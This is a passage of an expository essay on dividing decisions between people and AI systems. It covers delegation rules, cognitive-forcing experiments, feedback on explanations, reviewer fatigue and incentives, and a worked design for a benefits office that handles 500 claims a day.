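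Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives pain relief after surgery. A plain drip gives a fixed dose. An automatic pump could vary the dose using sensors, but sensors can't tell how much pain the patient feels. Other pumps let patients squeeze a trigger for more, and typically lock for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman would keep the trigger but let the machine choose a safe dose for that patient and explain why it limits the drug. Hospital staff would watch hundreds of pumps from a control centre and review the records.

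The pump works because the patient and the machine control different things. Giving both a lot of control over one yes-or-no answer is harder, since one of them has to prevail when they disagree. Shneiderman also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation, so designers can't yet easily prove that a product has a lot of both.

He doesn't want people to have high control over every task. An airbag has to open before anyone can respond, but people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He blames excessive automation for the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Its designers let an automatic system act on a single sensor, left the system out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. People can also have too much control, which is why some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test.

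Shneiderman insists that "Computers are not teammates". He thinks designers who try to make computers into partners neglect what computers do better than any person, and make it less clear that people are responsible for the result.

### Who gains from the design

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could imitate a person well enough to pass for one. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that too many researchers and companies still aim at imitation. A machine that can do a worker's job can replace her, and she then loses the bargaining power that came from being needed. Even if the country shared out the profits, people living on their share would have little power to stop someone from taking it away later.

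He prefers augmentation, by which he means letting people do things they could never do before. Experimenters use the word more broadly. He thinks augmentation also creates more wealth than automation. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of leisure and cheap clay pots, but their health would have been much worse than ours.

According to Brynjolfsson, researchers favour automation because copying a human ability gives them a target they know is achievable. Managers favour it because replacing a person with a machine in one task is easier than reorganising the work. American tax law encourages managers to automate, since in 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

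*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and says researchers have hardly tested it. Brynjolfsson's own example of Amazon shows this vagueness. He praises the company for reinventing bookselling rather than just putting robot cashiers in bookshops. Customers gained a far wider choice of books, but a cashier whose shop closed would probably call the change automation.

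Brynjolfsson's argument also doesn't show that keeping people involved makes decisions more accurate. If a hospital kept radiologists who made its software's diagnoses worse, the radiologists would keep their bargaining power, but more cancers would be missed. He mainly recommends fairer taxes and help with training, which could protect workers without harming patients in this way.

### The case for stepping aside

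Other people think that whoever is better at a decision should make it alone. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an early version of the chest X-ray study. The researchers concluded that, "unless the documented mistakes can be corrected", each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using the AI. Their proposal still uses both people and machines, but it divides the cases between them instead of having the AI advise radiologists.

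If the machine is at least as good as people on every kind of case and nobody can tell when it is wrong, a person adds only cost and mistakes, which would justify removing people altogether. An organisation therefore has to compare its human–AI design with the machine alone, as well as with what staff achieved before.

Machines also improve, so any division of labour may be temporary. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei calls the current state of software engineering a "centaur phase", after the mythical half-human, half-horse, because an engineer with an AI agent may now be more capable than either alone. He thinks this phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. Amodei's company sells such agents, but there is independent evidence that a good division of labour can quickly lose most of its value.

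### Sending only some cases to people

The evidence comes from the fact-checking experiment in which participants overrated their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used it to work out which statements a machine should classify as true or false and which it should leave to people. For each statement, an AI gives a calibrated probability x that it is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people get right after seeing x. The machine should decide when

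max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

If the AI's confidence that some statements are true is 95 per cent, and people who see that figure get 88 per cent of them right, the AI should decide those. If its confidence in others is only 55 per cent, and people get 70 per cent of them right, people should decide.

The economists measured V(x) in one round of the experiment, used it to predict how well five designs would perform, and then tested all five in a second round. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the best design, which outperformed full automation, the AI judged the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest with the AI's probability shown to them. But people did about as well on their share without seeing the probability, because it provides little information when the AI is unsure.

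Some organisations need a person to make every decision. When people did so, it clearly helped to show them the AI's probability. A three-way signal (likely false, uncertain or likely true) worked about as well as the exact number.

The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later, the best design still sent a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than the machine's alone. They assumed, without running a new experiment, that people would do as well as before at any given probability. But statements on which a better AI is uncertain may be harder for people too, which would make people's contribution even smaller.

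This supports Amodei's worry, at least for one task. The participants needed no training, and the statements came from a database of checked facts, so they had little information that the AI lacked. A doctor who can question her patient may keep her advantage for longer.

The rule also requires probabilities that organisations can trust. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a common arrangement in which one AI answers a question and another scores the answer, sending it back for another attempt if the score is too low. They prove that raising the pass mark doesn't always lower the share of wrong answers among those that pass. They therefore have experts check a set of pilot answers first:

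1. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among answers that no person reviews.
2. For each combination of pass mark and number of attempts, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors in the pilot if the true error rate were at that limit.
3. It approves a combination only if this would be very unlikely, with a stricter standard because it is testing many combinations at once.
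4. Among the approved combinations, it uses the one that releases the most answers, and experts do the remaining tasks.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5 per cent. As experts checked more pilot answers, the share of questions the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5 to about 24 per cent, with errors in about 1.2 per cent of released answers. Releasing answers just because they kept getting high scores either broke the limit or allowed at most 1.3 per cent of answers to be released. The method left three-quarters of the work with experts, but it gave the company evidence for handing over the rest. That evidence no longer applies if the company changes either AI or starts asking different kinds of questions.

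Sometimes people can choose what to hand over to AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents and decided when to rely on them. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. Players failed to use a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and followed a misleading one in 1.7 per cent. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence gave almost no indication of which was right, so players must have relied on something else, perhaps knowledge of their own strong subjects. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Gérard Cachon, a Wharton professor of operations, regards knowing when to let AI take a task as a valuable skill in itself.

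People and AI can also divide a job by type of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it, which is close to the division Licklider wanted. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. This suggests that expertise still helps, though experts may also have set clearer or easier tasks. The study doesn't show how well the agent would have done if it had also chosen the goals.

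Dividing the work also leaves people with less to review. MASAI's designers used this approach to save radiologists' time, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tests it for moderating large amounts of online content.

### Making people answer first

A person who is given the doubtful cases may still rely too heavily on the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

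Some workers saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing". The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
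| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced blind acceptance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With a forcing design, accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong. The figures imply that it fell about 5 points on the three-quarters the AI got right, from about 72 per cent when people saw the AI's suggestion at once to about 67 per cent.

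The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate, and chance could explain it. If it is real, forcing people to think would reduce accuracy whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. With an AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points. Campagner and colleagues found a similar problem among doctors, many of whom answered first and then rejected good advice. It therefore makes sense to ask people to answer first mainly in doubtful cases, or where missing an error would be very harmful.

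Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their results don't show that answering first works best. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. A manager who introduces such a design should expect complaints and check whether it helps the staff who most need it.

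### Explanations and feedback

Designers often hope that a machine's explanations will let people spot its mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* suggests that explanations help mainly when people also find out whether each answer was right. The paper re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and records which experiments gave people this feedback.

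| | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

This pattern makes sense because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation, and a person who never learns the outcome can't tell which explanations to distrust. She may take any explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. With feedback, she might notice that the machine tends to be wrong when it mentions a particular feature of the case.

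The evidence is still limited. The 24 comparisons with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, and the interval around their estimated effect includes zero. No study in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks.

The re-analysis also raises doubt about whether the experiments reflect long-term use. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Someone who uses a system for a year might learn its faults or stop looking for them. In the three studies with decision-by-decision records available, people learned to follow a better AI only when they had useful signs of when to trust it.

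An office can't always provide this kind of feedback, because some outcomes take years to appear. Instead, it can have a second official investigate a few cases thoroughly and tell the first official what she found. That feedback is only as good as the second official's judgement, but it arrives within days.

Designers can also change which information the AI uses. In Wharton's discussion, Alex Moehring said that a slightly weaker AI may sometimes help a person more if it relies on information the person hasn't already seen. A radiologist who combines such an AI's evidence with her own is less likely to give the same shadow on a scan double weight.

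### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Even a well-informed reviewer gets tired and loses skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the work itself makes this worse ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and regular practice without the AI. An agent should finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together instead of approving them one by one. Approval should come from someone who does not benefit from it.

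They would also watch for signs that review is failing. If staff spend less and less time on each case but keep approving the same share, they may have stopped reading. Managers could plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may aim at the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

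Their paper argues for these measures but does not test them. Some have supporting evidence, including Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown how well they all work together. It is also unclear how much review time would be lost to breaks and practice.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it, and the re-analysis gives some reason to think they learn when they get feedback. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reviewers also need breaks after hours of approving requests.

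Their most distinctive worry is that poor oversight could affect the AI system itself, because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

An employer also has to make careful checking worth a reviewer's effort. Suppose a reviewer needs £1 to compensate for the effort of examining a case properly, and would then find any error in it. If her only reward is a bonus for each error found, the bonus has to be at least £10 when one case in 10 contains an error, £50 when one in 50 does, and £1,000 when one in 1,000 does. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says this rising cost may lead managers to delay buying better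 AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Planting errors would give the reviewer more to find, so a smaller bonus would be enough, but it would not make the real errors easier to see.

### An office with 500 decisions a day

An office that receives 500 claims for emergency payments a day might combine these choices. If a proper review takes six minutes, one person working eight hours could review only 80 claims a day.

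Senior officials first judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose they decide that refusing a valid claim is four times as bad as paying an invalid one. Under the threshold formula, the office should refuse a claim only if the chance that it is invalid is at least 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The officials publish that figure and their reasons.

They then decide which cases are clear. The machine pays claims with less than a 5 per cent chance of being invalid and refuses those with more than a 95 per cent chance. Before it starts, staff check a set of pilot decisions, as Cho and Sun recommend, to make sure these probabilities are accurate. If 450 of the 500 claims are clear, staff decide the other 50. If the law requires a person to make every refusal, staff also decide the claims the machine would refuse.

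The other 50 go to a reviewer, who can telephone the claimant or ask for a document. She doesn't see the machine's probability, because the fact-checking experiment suggests that an uncertain prediction would add little, and seeing it first could pull her own estimate towards it. After investigating, she refuses a claim only if she thinks it is at least 80 per cent likely to be invalid.

Anyone can appeal, and a different official hears the appeal. Staff also audit 20 of the machine's 450 decisions, chosen at random. They draw the sample from payments as well as refusals because people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal. Each auditor reaches her own decision before she sees the machine's.

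| Work for staff each day | Cases | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claims | 50 | 6 | 300 minutes |
| Appeals | 5 | 12 | 60 minutes |
| Random audit | 20 | 6 | 120 minutes |

This comes to eight hours. The office should employ at least two people to do it, so that they can hear appeals against each other's decisions, take breaks and practise on some clear claims without the machine.

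If a share e of the machine's decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 149 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. At 20 decisions a day, the audit takes about eight working days to check that many. But auditors miss errors too. If they recognise only half of them, they will find an error in only 1 per cent of cases, and the office will need 299 cases, or 15 working days, for a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

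Suppose the auditors check 149 decisions and find nothing wrong. If they recognise every error, the office can be fairly confident that the machine's error rate is below 2 per cent. If they recognise half, it can only be confident that the rate is below about 4 per cent. The office could plant errors to find out which case is closer to the truth.

The audit can't correct most mistakes. At an error rate of 2 per cent, nine of the 450 decisions each day will be wrong, and a sample of 20 will contain fewer than one of them on average. If nine errors a day is too many, the office has to send more claims to people, for example by letting the machine decide only when its confidence is at least 98 per cent.

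Random sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one decision in a thousand is disastrous, the office would need nearly 3,000 sampled cases, or about 150 working days, for a 95 per cent chance of including one. It should separately check very large payments and claims from people in danger. Small groups also need separate checks. If 5 per cent of claimants have a disability that the machine handles badly, a sample of 149 will include only about seven of them.

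### What to measure and when to redraw the division

Wharton Human AI Research advises firms to test how people and AI perform together, because a better AI doesn't necessarily make a better team. This office would also need to know how each performs alone. It can have the machine record a decision on the 50 doubtful claims without showing it to anyone, and the blind audit already shows what staff would have decided on some of the clear claims. Another official should investigate a random share of cases in more depth to establish the right answer. The office can then count the mistakes made by staff alone, by the machine alone and by the two together, counting a wrongful refusal four times as much as a wrongful payment.

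Suppose the office establishes the right answer for 1,000 doubtful claims and finds that reviewers got 800 right, while the machine would have got 700. Having people decide these claims therefore improves the results. If a new version of the machine gets 850 right on a similar set, and its mistakes are no more harmful than the reviewers', the office should let it decide more of these claims, unless there is another reason to keep people, such as a claimant's right to discuss her case with someone. Reviewers might still do better on a particular kind of claim, such as those from people who have just left hospital, and the office could leave those to them.

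The division of work can also move back towards people. Fraudsters may learn what the machine checks for, or a change in the rules may make its past cases a poor guide to new ones. The office should retest whenever it changes the machine, the rules or many of its staff, and whenever audits find more errors than it has agreed to accept. It should also retest on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, because gradual changes may otherwise go unnoticed.

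Officials should also review the four-to-one ratio. If claimants describe going hungry after a wrongful refusal, officials might raise it to nine to one, so that staff refuse a claim only when they are at least 90 per cent sure it is invalid.

Whenever the office gives the machine more work, it has to consider what would happen if the machine failed. Two reviewers could handle 160 claims a day without it, but only if they had stayed in practice. The other 340 claimants would have to wait, so the office should decide beforehand whose claims come first and where it could find more staff.
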